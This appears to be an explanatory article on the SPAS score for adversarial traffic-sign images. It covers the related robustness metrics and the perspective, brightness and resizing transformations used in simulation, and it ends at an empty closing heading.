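# Simulated physical attack success: scoring how well adversarial images survive random brightness, perspective and resizing changes

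## Why adversarial images are tested under simulated camera conditions

Simulated physical attack success (SPAS) is a score for adversarial images, which are images altered to make a classifier mislabel them. Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *DARTS*, a paper on attacks against the traffic-sign recognition of self-driving cars, to estimate how an adversarial image would fare in front of a camera without printing it. They randomly changed each image's brightness, perspective and size on a computer and counted how often the classifier still gave the label the attacker wanted. The score addresses an older problem: images that fool a classifier as digital files often stop doing so when they are printed and viewed through a camera.

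### Classifiers and the attacks on them

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes an image's pixel values and outputs a confidence score for every label on a fixed list. Its answer is the label with the highest score. ImageNet, the photograph collection used in several of the experiments below, has 1,000 labels, including "tabby cat" and "washer"; a traffic sign classifier may have a few dozen. The classifier still scores every label when an image shows nothing on the list, though a system can be designed to discard low-scoring answers.

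An attacker makes an adversarial image by changing the pixel values of a clean image until the classifier ranks a wrong label first. The changes can be too small for a person to notice. They are also not random. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio point out in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2016) that classifiers mislabel adversarial images far more often than images with random noise, even when the noise is much stronger.

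An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, such as "yield" or "speed limit" for a stop sign. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the specific wrong label the attacker chose beforehand, called the target class. Sitawarin and colleagues study only targeted attacks because they consider them more realistic for someone who wants to mislead a car.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. With white-box access, the attacker has the classifier's architecture and weights, and can calculate how to change each pixel to push the scores in the desired direction. With black-box access, the attacker has neither, and commonly builds the adversarial image against their own model, relying on transfer, the tendency of such images to work on other classifiers too. Sitawarin and colleagues argue that an attacker could get close to white-box access to a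 car's classifier by buying or renting a car of the same type, feeding images to its classifier and training a close copy on the outputs.

### From the file to the photograph

All these calculations concern one exact grid of pixel values, which the classifier never receives from a printed object. The printer replaces colours and loses detail, the paper has its own surface, and the camera adds the effects of light, angle, distance and its own sensor. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 100 studies, distinguishes physical attacks by these two steps, manufacturing (here, printing) and re-sampling (capture by the camera). It also notes that digital adversarial images do not consistently keep their strength in the physical world.

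Kurakin and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of the loss. They used three methods to attack Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, with white-box access. Their "fast" method takes a single step, moving every pixel value up or down by the same amount ε, in whichever direction makes the correct label less likely. The adversarial image is X + ε·sign(∇J), where X is the clean image and J is the classifier's error on the correct label. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and ε ranged from 2 to 16. The basic iterative method takes many steps of size 1, recalculating the direction after each, and never moves a pixel value more than ε from its original value. The third method is also iterative, but it targets the label the classifier finds least likely for the clean image.

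For each method and each value of ε, they took 102 random images, printed the clean and adversarial versions side by side on an office printer, and photographed the sheets with a phone. Codes in the corners of each sheet let a program straighten the photograph and cut out the images. They took the photographs by hand in normal indoor light, with the phone pointed roughly straight at the page. They then repeated the experiment with 102 images chosen because the attack worked especially well on the digital files. For these, the classifier had to label the clean image correctly and the adversarial one wrongly, with a confidence of at least 0.8.

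The table below shows the results at ε = 16. Its last two columns give the share of successful adversarial images that were classified correctly once photographed.

| Method | Correct label, digital file | Correct label, photograph | Attacks undone, random images | Attacks undone, hand-picked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (one step) | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
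| Least-likely class (iterative) | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

The least-likely-class method was by far the strongest when the classifier read the image files directly. The classifier got only 1 percent of its images right, yet the method was the weakest in photographs. The crude one-step method lost almost none of its effect when its images were photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative methods make subtler changes, which depend on fine relations between pixel values and which a camera easily destroys. Similarly, for both iterative methods, choosing the images on which the attack had been most confident made the results in photographs worse, so digital success would have been a poor guide to which images to print.

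Two features of the experiment make the loss look smaller than it would be on a road. First, the classifier also misread about 20 to 30 percent of the clean photographs in these runs, so the attack did not cause every wrong label on an adversarial photograph. Second, the tables record only whether the classifier returned the correct label. For the targeted method, this means that at most 40 percent of the photographs can have been classified as the target class, and the true figure may be much lower.

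The team also tried the images on a phone app that ran a different classifier. Some of the printed images fooled it too, making this an early black-box attack through a camera. To find out which parts of the photographic process weakened the attacks, they applied artificial changes, one at a time, to the digital files of 1,000 images. Changes in brightness and contrast had little effect, while blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80 or 90 percent of the iterative attacks. These tests were a step towards scoring attacks under simulated camera conditions.

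### The dispute over changes of view

The straightened indoor photographs could not test a change of viewpoint. Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, had already found that very small changes could undo an attack. On AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, the correct label was among the top five answers for 78.4 percent of clean images and 0.5 percent of adversarial ones. Cropping the adversarial images to the object and enlarging the crop to the usual input size raised the figure back to 78.0 percent. A small sideways shift had nearly the same effect. Their explanation is that a network trained on objects at many positions and sizes can still recognize an object that has been moved or enlarged, but nothing in its training makes the attacker's pattern survive the same change.

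These were the smallest alterations that produced an error, so it makes sense that they were easy to undo. When the alterations were stronger but still hardly visible, cropping and shifting recovered 30 to 40 percentage points of the lost accuracy, but no longer all of it.

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues applied the objection to road signs in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They worked mainly with YOLO, a detector, which has to find the objects in a scene before labelling them, whereas a classifier only labels the image it is given. They printed clean and adversarial stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, equivalent to a few metres from a full-size sign. At 0.5 metres, one iterative attack worked fairly well, and YOLO detected 29 percent of the adversarial signs compared with 65 percent of the clean ones. At 1.5 metres,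 the attack had almost no effect, and YOLO detected 27 percent of the adversarial signs and 28 percent of the clean ones.

Lu and colleagues then fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely misclassified the adversarial signs. It labelled one of them a "sports ball" in two frames and a stop sign in all the others. A car that takes a majority vote over successive frames would ignore such an error, and they concluded that "we might not need to worry about it in many real circumstances".

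Lu and colleagues' data are less one-sided than their paper's title. At 1.5 metres YOLO missed almost three quarters of the clean signs, so an attack had few detections left to prevent. One pattern, computed with the one-step method against a separate sign classifier, worked better from further away. It cut detection from 30 to 7 percent at 1.5 metres, but only from 67 to 47 percent at half a metre. Lu and colleagues attributed this to its coarser texture. A pattern therefore seems to work best at a particular distance, rather than steadily weakening as the camera moves back. More importantly, all their attacks had been calculated for a single fixed view. They expressly left open whether anyone could build a pattern that works from most views.

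OpenAI responded within days with a post of 17 July, *Robust adversarial inputs*, in which Athalye (2017) agreed that standard attacks are fragile. Inception v3 labelled an altered picture of a cat "desktop computer", but the label went back to "tabby cat" at a zoom of 1.002, which widens a 500-pixel picture by one pixel. But Athalye also presented images that kept their wrong label through random changes of zoom, rotation and position.

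The accompanying paper, *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye and Sutskever, 2017), describes the method, called expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises an image for its average success over random transformations. The two sides therefore agreed on how standard attacks behave but disagreed on how much an attacker could improve them. Athalye and Sutskever also printed their images and found that they still fooled the classifier through a phone camera from several distances and angles, though they demonstrated this on video and gave no success rate.

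The sceptics also questioned a test by Ivan Evtimov's group, which had made physical stop signs that a classifier misread even from a moving car. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the same images and videos, and both found the signs about as well as ordinary ones. Evtimov's group had cropped the sign out of each frame and resized it before classification. The critics argued that a neat crop removes most of the effect of distance and angle, while a real detector places its boxes loosely, so the pattern's position would keep changing. They accepted that detectors might be vulnerable, but said nobody had yet shown it.

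Two months later, three of the four sceptics published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They optimised a stop-sign pattern over frames from a dozen videos and produced three versions. All three reliably fooled Faster R-CNN when a program pasted them into new videos. When the patterns were printed and stuck to a real stop sign, two worked only occasionally. The third, which was much more extreme, worked better, but Lu and colleagues acknowledge that poor contrast with a tree behind the sign may have helped.

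Researchers once disputed whether printed attacks could work at all, but many studies have since demonstrated robust ones. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists six successful studies on traffic signs from 2017 to 2024. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a 97 percent success rate against the built-in sign recognition of production cars.

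Attack success is still uneven. Wang and colleagues tested published attacks on four commercial car models. Of the 30 combinations of sign, attack, source model and car, 28 had no effect, and the overall success rate was 6.67 percent.

### Why a cheap score is useful

Digital results are still a poor guide to which attack will work best in print. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, designed printed patterns to hide cars from an overhead detector. On digital images, strips laid around the car worked best, lowering the detector's confidence by 85.5 percent on average, compared with 72.6 percent for a patch on the roof. With real prints, the roof patch worked better. For parked cars in sunlight on a side street, it lowered confidence to between 25 and 29 percent of its normal level, while the strips lowered it only to between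 43 and 75 percent.

A physical test can be too small to show whether a simulation's prediction was right. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) optimised their decals within the limits of the colours their printer could reproduce, the size of a flat panel on a vehicle, and the loss of fine detail at altitude. They detected no effect from the printed decals, but their data could only rule out success rates above 13.3 percent. The simulation had predicted 12.1 percent, so the prediction may have been right.

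Larger trials would help, but they take a lot of work. Somebody has to print each sign, mount it, drive past it and label the footage, then repeat this in different light. Computing another adversarial image takes much less work. Sitawarin and colleagues made 140 images from seven company logos, with each image aimed at a randomly chosen traffic sign, and needed about a minute per image. They call physical evaluation by hand "prohibitively expensive", and used tests on the computer to choose which images to test on the road.

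## How the score is computed

Choosing which signs to print requires a score for each image, and comparing two attacks requires a score for each set of images. The same count gives both. Sitawarin and colleagues make it on finished adversarial images, in four steps:

1. Take N adversarial images, each with its own target class.
2. For each image, draw ten composite transformations at random. Each consists of a perspective change, a brightness change and a resizing, and produces one transformed copy.
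3. Feed all 10N copies to the classifier and note the label it ranks first.
4. Count the hits, meaning the copies that receive the target class of the image they came from, and divide by 10N.

The copies go directly to the classifier, and a copy counts as a hit if the target class ranks first, by any margin. SPAS doesn't use the detector or confidence threshold that the recognition system in DARTS uses on the road.

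In symbols, f is the classifier, x̃ᵢ is the i-th adversarial image, Tᵢ is its target class, and τᵢⱼ is the j-th transformation drawn for it:

SPAS = (1/10N) · Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[f(τᵢⱼ(x̃ᵢ)) = Tᵢ]

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false, so the double sum is the number of hits.

For a single image, the score is its number of hits divided by ten, so it can only be a multiple of 10 percent. Sitawarin and colleagues also use the term for single images, and show a selection with a SPAS of 100 percent.

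The SPAS of a set is the average of its images' scores, so it does not show how those scores are spread. In DARTS, the 140 adversarial images made from logos had a SPAS of 65.07 percent, or 911 hits among 1,400 copies. This could mean that 91 images always work and the other 49 almost never do, or that every image works about two times in three. The first case would be better for an attacker, who would have 91 reliable signs to print. Sitawarin and colleagues argue that an attacker needs only a few good signs, so even a success rate of 50 percent is high.

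The code is public. Princeton University's repository for the paper has a notebook, Run_Robust_Attack, that covers both making the images and evaluating them.

### Virtual success and deterioration

SPAS alone does not show whether a low score comes from the transformations or from an attack that was weak to begin with. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore also report virtual attack success (VAS), the share of the N adversarial images that the classifier assigns to the target class with no random transformation. They compare the two in the deterioration rate:

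Deterioration rate = 1 − SPAS/VAS

The rate is 0 percent if SPAS equals VAS and 100 percent if no transformed copy is a hit. It is undefined if VAS is 0.

An invented set of three adversarial images shows how the numbers fit together.

| Image | Target class when untransformed? | Hits among ten copies | Score of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 9 | 90% |
| B | Yes | 3 | 30% |
| C | No | 3 | 30% |

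Two of the three images work untransformed, so VAS is 66.7 percent. Fifteen of the 30 copies work, so SPAS is 50 percent. The deterioration rate is 1 − 50/66.7, or 25 percent.

Image C fails unaltered but succeeds in three of its copies. This can happen when the classifier scores the target class just below another label, and a slight tilt or darkening is enough to reverse their order. Such images are important for interpreting the deterioration rate.

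### The results in DARTS

Sitawarin and colleagues trained their classifiers on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a collection of 51,839 images of 43 types of sign, each 32 by 32 pixels. Their white-box classifier labelled 98.5 percent of the validation images correctly. They then made three sets of adversarial images from high-resolution pictures:

- **Traffic signs.** They altered 22 photographs and drawings of real signs, aiming each at 20 randomly chosen target classes, for 440 attacks.
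- **Logos.** They did the same with seven circular logos, for 140 attacks.
- **Custom signs.** They combined blank circular signs in three colours with six shapes, such as a heart, a star or the words "Hello, World!". For each of the 18 designs they made ten attacks, or 180 in all. The attack could colour the shape however it liked but could not touch the rest of the sign.

For the black-box test, Sitawarin and colleagues showed the same images to a second classifier with a different architecture, trained on the same data. Sharing training data helps the attacker, though they point out that such datasets are often public. The table gives the results. The black-box deterioration rates are calculated from the published VAS and SPAS.

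| Attack set | White-box VAS | White-box SPAS | White-box deterioration | Black-box VAS | Black-box SPAS | Black-box deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 54.34% | 36.65% | 32.6% | 7.14% | 6.08% | 14.8% |
| Logos | 85.71% | 65.07% | 24.1% | 14.28% | 12.57% | 12.0% |
| Custom signs | 29.44% | 18.72% | 36.4% | 3.33% | 6.00% | −80% |

With white-box access, the logos did best on both scores, possibly because a logo has no correct label for the attack to overcome. When Sitawarin and colleagues applied 100 random transformations to each clean logo, the classifier's answers varied from copy to copy and had low confidence on average. It recognised real traffic signs consistently and with near certainty. The custom signs did worst, and Sitawarin and colleagues attribute this to the limit on where the attack could add colour.

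A VAS of 54 percent is low for an attacker who knows the classifier's weights. The same method achieved a VAS of 99.07 percent and a SPAS of 95.50 percent on 1,000 ordinary test images from the German collection. Sitawarin and colleagues give two likely reasons for the gap. On the high-resolution pictures, the attack could alter the sign but not its background. The method also calculates its changes at 32 by 32 pixels, enlarges them to fit the printable picture, and has to shrink the result again for the classifier. This resizing can make an attack fail before any random transformation is applied. Those failures lower the VAS, so the deterioration rate measures only the further loss from the random transformations.

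Against the second classifier, SPAS fell to about a sixth of its white-box value for traffic signs and a fifth for logos. The deterioration rates also fell, to less than half of their white-box values, so a low deterioration rate does not mean the attack is strong. For logos, the rate was 12 percent in the black-box test, although only about one copy in eight was a hit.

In the white-box test, the classifier's average confidence in the target class for successful attacks was between 0.95 and 0.98 on the three sets. In the black-box test, it was 0.93 for traffic signs, 0.87 for logos and 0.72 for custom signs. A recognition system with a strict confidence threshold could discard some of the successful attacks on custom signs that SPAS includes.

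Sitawarin and colleagues also attacked a classifier hardened by adversarial training, which means training on adversarial images with their correct labels. They made these images with the one-step method because their own attack would have been too slow. On ordinary test images, VAS fell from 99.07 to 36.35 percent and SPAS from 95.50 to 27.52 percent. The deterioration rate rose from 3.6 to 24.3 percent, so the transformations also removed a larger share of the attack's remaining successes. They found that attacks starting from logos and blank signs can do better than attacks starting from traffic signs against this defence, which was trained only on altered traffic signs.

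The published percentages for logos and custom signs match the stated image totals: 85.71 percent is 120 of 140 logo images, and 29.44 percent is 53 of 180 custom signs. The traffic-sign percentages do not match the stated total of 440, because a VAS of 7.14 percent would be 31.4 images. Both traffic-sign VAS values instead match a total of 392, with 213 successes in the white-box test and 28 in the black-box test, so 48 attacks seem to be missing from the count. Misread originals cannot be the reason, because both classifiers labelled all the clean signs correctly.

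### Why the deterioration rate can be negative

The deterioration rate is minus 80 percent in the black-box result for custom signs. It therefore cannot be the share of successful attacks that the transformations undo, because a share cannot be negative.

A VAS of 3.33 percent means that 6 of the 180 images worked untransformed. A SPAS of 6.00 percent means that 108 of the 1,800 transformed copies were hits. Each image had ten copies, so the six working images account for at most 60 hits. The remaining hits, at least 48, came from copies of at least five images that had failed untransformed, like image C in the invented set.

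A little algebra shows how much these extra hits matter. Let q be the share of hits among copies of images that worked untransformed, and r the share among copies of images that failed. Then

SPAS = VAS · q + (1 − VAS) · r

and dividing by VAS gives

SPAS/VAS = q + r · (1 − VAS)/VAS

The share of successes that survive is q. The deterioration rate equals 1 − q only if r is zero or every image worked untransformed; otherwise it understates the loss. In the invented set, 12 of the 20 copies of images A and B are hits, so the transformations undid 40 percent of their attacks, while the deterioration rate is 25 percent.

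The size of the error depends on VAS. For the white-box logos, 120 images worked and 20 failed, so r has a weight of one sixth. For the black-box custom signs, 6 worked and 174 failed, so r has a weight of 29. If every copy of the six working images had been a hit, an r of less than 3 percent would have produced the rate of minus 80 percent.

The uncertainty is considerable even for the logos. Between 0 and 200 of the 911 hits could have come from the 200 copies of the 20 failed images, so the 1,200 copies of working images had between 711 and 911 hits. The transformations therefore undid between 24.1 and 40.8 percent of the successful attacks, and the published deterioration rate is the bottom of that range.

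In their appendix, Sitawarin and colleagues describe the deterioration rate as the fraction of adversarial images that "remain adversarial" under simulated conditions. This description conflicts with their formula, which measures a loss, and with their later statement that a higher rate means a less robust attack.

Some hits on failed images may be luck. A classifier choosing at random among 43 labels would assign the target class to 2.3 percent of copies, or about 42 of 1,800. Sitawarin and colleagues found that the label of a clean blank sign depends heavily on its orientation and brightness, so random transformations could easily make some copies land on the target class without the attack. The copies of one image also resemble each other, so 108 hits are weaker evidence than 108 independent successes.

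One way to check for lucky hits is to apply the same transformations to the clean images and count how often they are classified as the target class. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, who devised EOT, did this for 1,000 ImageNet images with randomly chosen target classes and got the target class in 0.01 percent of cases, so luck explains almost none of their results. However, their classifier had 1,000 labels, which makes an accidental hit much less likely than with 43.

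### Four related scores

Kurakin and colleagues had already defined a score that cannot be negative, the destruction rate, which is the share of working attacks that a transformation undoes. The photograph results in the previous section were destruction rates. The denominator is the number of images that, before the transformation, the classifier labels correctly when clean and wrongly when adversarial. The numerator is the number of these images whose adversarial version the classifier labels correctly after the transformation. The calculation excludes failed attacks, so the rate always lies between 0 and 100 percent.

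The destruction rate is untargeted, however. If an attack aims to have a stop sign classified as "yield" but the transformed image is classified as "speed limit 30", the attack has missed its target class but still counts as surviving. A targeted version could take the transformed copies of images that reached the target class untransformed and measure the share that no longer reach it. This share is 1 − q, and computing it needs no more runs of the classifier than SPAS and VAS already do.

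Athalye and colleagues call their score adversariality. It is the probability that one adversarial image receives the target class under a transformation drawn at random from a chosen distribution:

Adversariality = E[C(t(x′), y)]

Here x′ is the adversarial image, t is the random transformation, y is the target class, and C is 1 if the classifier gives that label and 0 otherwise. E is the average over all possible draws of t. Because it is impossible to try every draw, the average was estimated with 1,000 random transformations per image. The mean over the 1,000 images tested was 96.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points between images.

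*GRAPHITE* (Feng, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2020) uses a score with the same definition, called transform-robustness. GRAPHITE is a method for designing attacks that fit on small stickers, and it scores images changed only inside the sticker's outline. In their white-box tests, Feng and colleagues estimated the score with 100 transformations per image. SPAS for a single image estimates the same kind of probability from ten draws. The three scores are not directly comparable because each team chose its own distribution of transformations, and a milder one gives a higher score.

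Feng and colleagues also set a pass mark for each image's score. Their white-box method keeps reducing the altered area while it can still find an attack with a transform-robustness above 80 percent. Of 90 combinations of starting sign and target class, 84 (93 percent) passed, with an average score of 80.6 percent. The average over all 90 was 77.53 percent, so the six failures must have averaged about 35 percent. A reader who saw only this overall average could wrongly conclude that the method narrowly misses its pass mark.

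The fourth score, the physical adversarial success rate, comes from Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*. They displayed each adversarial sign and its clean original on a television screen and photographed both from the same positions, so the changes of view were real, not simulated. The score is the share of views in which the classifier gives the adversarial sign any wrong label, counting only views in which it reads the clean sign correctly. One sign, photographed from 28 positions, scored 0.96. With at most 28 views counted, this means the attack failed in exactly one of them.

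An earlier draft of DARTS combined features of these scores. It required a hit on the target class, as SPAS does, but excluded every transformation under which the classifier misclassified the clean image. The draft and the later version report the same traffic-sign results, so those results may still come from the stricter formula. The black-box SPAS of 6.08 percent also suggests this, because no whole number of hits among 3,920 copies (ten for each of 392 images) gives that percentage.

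An invented example shows how the choice of formula affects the score. An attacker alters a stop sign so that a classifier reads it as "yield", and the attack works on the untransformed image. Under ten random transformations, the classifier labels the altered sign "yield" five times, gives it another wrong label three times and labels it "stop" twice. Under the same transformations, it labels the clean sign "stop" eight times. It misreads the clean sign under the other two, and under those two it also gives the altered sign a wrong label other than "yield".

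| Score | Numerator | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAS of one image, adversariality, transform-robustness | Copies read as the target class | All copies | 5/10 = 50% |
| SPAS in the earlier draft of DARTS | Copies read as the target class, clean sign read correctly | Copies with the clean sign read correctly | 5/8 = 62.5% |
| Physical adversarial success rate (Morgulis and colleagues) | Copies with any wrong label, clean sign read correctly | Copies with the clean sign read correctly | 6/8 = 75% |
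| Destruction rate (Kurakin and colleagues), averaged over the ten transformations | Copies with the correct label again | Copies of attacks that worked untransformed | 2/10 = 20% |

The first two rows have the same five hits. Leaving out two difficult views raises the score by 12.5 points, although the attack has not improved. Counting any wrong label as a hit adds another 12.5 points.

Leaving out views in which the classifier mislabels the clean image matters most when any wrong label counts as a success. In the tests by Athalye and colleagues, the classifier mislabeled 30 percent of the transformed clean images on average. An untargeted score over all views would count such errors as successes for the attack. The correction matters less for a targeted score, at least when the classifier almost never assigns the target class to clean images.

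Leaving out copies whose clean version is misread also has drawbacks. A car still encounters signs at awkward angles and in poor light, and a score without these difficult views describes the attack only under conditions where recognition is easy. It also excludes cases where the classifier misreads both the clean and the adversarial sign but reads only the adversarial one as "yield", which is the result the attacker intended. Logos and blank signs have no correct label among the 43, so a rule that requires the clean image to be read correctly cannot apply to them, whereas dividing by all copies works for all three sets.

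## The three random transformations: perspective, brightness and resizing

All these formulas count labels on transformed copies, so the scores depend on how, and how much, the transformations change the pixels. Sitawarin and colleagues chose three transformations to simulate changes in the viewing angle, the light, and the number of pixels the sign fills in the frame as a car drives towards it.

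### Perspective

A square sign looks square to a camera directly in front of it. From one side it looks narrower, and its far edge looks shorter than its near edge. A perspective transformation reproduces this by moving every point (x, y) of the image to a new point (x′, y′):

x′ = (ax + by + c) / (gx + hy + 1)

y′ = (dx + ey + f) / (gx + hy + 1)

Programs store the eight free numbers a to h in a 3 by 3 matrix with the rows (a, b, c), (d, e, f) and (g, h, 1). The ninth entry can stay at 1 because multiplying all nine entries by the same nonzero number does not change where the matrix sends any point.

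A program can make a random change of view by shifting each corner of the image a little and solving for the eight numbers in the matrix. Each corner's new position gives two equations, one for x′ and one for y′, so four corners give eight equations for the eight unknowns. These equations have exactly one solution as long as no three corners lie on a line.

Take an image of 32 by 32 pixels, with x counted from the left and y from the top. Leave the two left corners where they are, and move the right ones from (32, 0) and (32, 32) to (24, 4) and (24, 28), as if the right edge had turned away from the camera. The solution is a = 1, d = 1/6, e = 1 and g = 1/96, with b, c, f and h all zero. The centre of the sign, (16, 16), then moves as follows:

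- The divisor is 16/96 + 1 = 7/6.
- x′ = 16 ÷ 7/6 = 13.7.
- y′ = (16/6 + 16) ÷ 7/6 = 16.

The turned sign is 24 pixels wide. The nearer half takes up 13.7 pixels and the further half only 10.3, as with a real sign seen from the side.

The numbers g and h produce this foreshortening. If both are zero, the divisor is always 1, and the formula can only rotate, scale, shift or shear the image (shearing slants a square into a parallelogram). These changes keep parallel edges parallel and the centre in the middle. They are all special cases of the perspective transformation, so one random matrix can combine them.

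With a flat sign and an ideal lens, a single 3 by 3 matrix can represent the view from any camera position. Feng and colleagues build this matrix by multiplying three parts. The first turns and moves the sign relative to the camera, the second projects it onto the camera's image plane, and the third converts positions on that plane into pixels. One matrix isn't enough for solid objects, because turning them brings new surfaces into view, and Athalye and colleagues used a three-dimensional renderer for such objects. For flat images, they left out perspective and used only rotation within the picture, scaling and shifting.

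Once the points have moved, the program has to fill a regular grid of pixels again. A new pixel rarely falls exactly on an old one, so it usually receives a weighted average of the old pixels around it. The weights are fixed for any single random draw, so an attacker can calculate how a change to the original image alters the transformed copy, and can use this to optimise an attack through the transformation.

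### Brightness

Sitawarin and colleagues adjust brightness with what they call the simplest method. They add the same constant to the red, green and blue values of every pixel, then set any result below 0 (black) to 0 and any result above 1 (full intensity) to 1.

Adding a constant leaves the differences between pixels intact, so it would hardly disturb an attacker's pattern without clipping, which can erase those differences. The table shows a faint four-pixel pattern on a mid-grey area and on a nearly white one, before and after adding 0.15.

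| Area | Before | After adding 0.15 | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-grey | 0.40, 0.49, 0.42, 0.47 | 0.55, 0.64, 0.57, 0.62 | 0.55, 0.64, 0.57, 0.62 |
| Nearly white | 0.88, 0.97, 0.90, 0.95 | 1.03, 1.12, 1.05, 1.10 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

The two patterns have the same contrast, but only the first survives. Subtracting 0.15 would likewise erase a pattern on a nearly black area. The test is therefore hardest on attacks that hide faint changes in the white face or black digits of a speed limit sign, and easy on attacks that use mid-range brightness values. This fits Kurakin and colleagues' finding that changing brightness alone had little effect on attacks.

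Morgulis and colleagues, who extended the DARTS method to attack a production car, object that adding a constant models outdoor light poorly. Stronger light multiplies what each part of a sign reflects, so a white area brightens much more than a black one. Adding a constant brightens both equally, which turns black into grey.

They instead convert the image to YUV, a format in which Y is the pixel's luminance (overall brightness) and U and V carry its colour. They multiply Y by a random factor s and convert back. In the standard conversion, Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B, while U and V record the differences B − Y and R − Y. Because these differences stay fixed, the method still adds the same amount, (s − 1)·Y, to red, green and blue, but that amount is larger for bright pixels and zero for black ones.

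For a grey pixel, this is the same as multiplying all three channels by s, as stronger light would, but brightening a saturated colour this way adds some of every channel and makes the colour paler. The difference had little effect on the attacks by Morgulis and colleagues, which they restricted almost entirely to shades of grey. For any given s, the new values are a linear function of the old ones until they are clipped. DARTS also clips values, although Morgulis and colleagues count the added non-linearity as an advantage of their method.

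Feng and colleagues use gamma correction, which raises each channel value to a power:

x_out = x_in^γ

An exponent below 1 brightens the image and an exponent above 1 darkens it. The result doesn't need clipping, because a number between 0 and 1 stays in that range when raised to a positive power. Different values also stay different, apart from rounding. With an exponent of 0.62, the spread of the nearly white pattern in the table above would shrink from 0.09 to about 0.06.

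Gamma correction cannot change channel values of 0 or 1, because 0 to any positive power is 0 and 1 to any power is 1. Pure blue, with channel values (0, 0, 1), therefore looks the same under every simulated light. Feng and colleagues noticed this gap when a sticker with a lot of blue failed outdoors.

Athalye and colleagues added a constant to the pixel values in their two-dimensional test, as in DARTS. For objects they meant to manufacture, they also multiplied the values by a factor between 0.5 and 2. They shifted and scaled each colour channel separately as well, to allow for a 3D printer's colour errors.

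The next table shows the four models applied to the same pixels. The settings are illustrative, chosen so that each model raises a mid-grey pixel from 0.5 to 0.65.

| Model | Black (0) | Dark grey (0.2) | Mid-grey (0.5) | Light grey (0.9) | Pure blue (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 1 (clipped) | (0.15, 0.15, 1) |
| Multiply luminance by 1.3 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 1 (clipped) | (0.03, 0.03, 1) |
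| Gamma correction, exponent 0.62 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.94 | (0, 0, 1) |
| Multiply by 1.2, then add 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 1 (clipped) | (0.05, 0.05, 1) |

The brightness models give the same result for mid-grey only because their settings were chosen to match there, and they give different results for almost every other colour. Two teams using different models can therefore score the same attack differently, even if they brighten their images by the same amount on average, depending on whether the attack's pattern sits in dark, light or strongly coloured parts of the sign.

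### Resizing

An attack in DARTS starts as a change of 32 by 32 pixels, which Sitawarin and colleagues enlarge for printing. On the 30-inch posters for their road tests, each pixel became a patch about an inch wide. When the car's camera films the poster, the detector crops the sign from the frame and shrinks it back to 32 by 32 pixels.

The size of that cut-out depends on the distance to the sign, and the random resizing imitates this variation. The classifier takes only 32 by 32 pixel images, so the simulation must return each resized copy to its original size.

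Sitawarin and colleagues use bilinear interpolation, which gives each new pixel a weighted average of the four nearest old ones, with more weight for the closer ones. In a single row of pixels, only the two nearest count. Here are two rows of eight pixels, shrunk to half their length and then enlarged again:

| Pattern | Original | Half size | Enlarged again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 0.7, 0.3, 0.7, 0.3, 0.7, 0.3, 0.7, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
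| Coarse | 0.7, 0.7, 0.3, 0.3, 0.7, 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.7, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 |

The fine pattern turns into an even grey, and enlarging the image cannot restore it. After enlargement, the coarse pattern has less contrast, but its light and dark parts are still in the right places. A shift of half a pixel is a much smaller change than halving the size, but it also erases the fine pattern, because every new pixel falls midway between a 0.7 and a 0.3. A perspective change causes many such fractional shifts.

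Attackers can prepare for this. Sitawarin and colleagues set a minimum size for the total change, because very small changes can disappear in printing and filming. Feng and colleagues calculate their changes at 32 by 32 pixels and enlarge them to 244 by 244, partly because a camera can pick up the resulting blocks more easily. Morgulis and colleagues instead attacked a classifier with a 128 by 128 pixel input, hoping that a finer pattern would enlarge better, but they saw no strong evidence that it did.

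In DARTS, Sitawarin and colleagues found that varying the range of the random resizing made no significant difference, which is surprising given how much damage interpolation can do. They give no figures or explanation. One likely reason is that their high-resolution attacks already enlarge and shrink the image before the random transformations begin, which leaves few fine patterns for another resizing to destroy. The perspective change also averages neighbouring pixels, so it may have much of the same effect.

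Distance can still matter on the road despite this result. When Lu and colleagues moved their camera from 0.5 to 1.5 metres, one attack lost almost all its effect. A real change of distance also introduces blur, sensor noise and a different crop from the detector, which clean resizing does not reproduce.

### Combining the three

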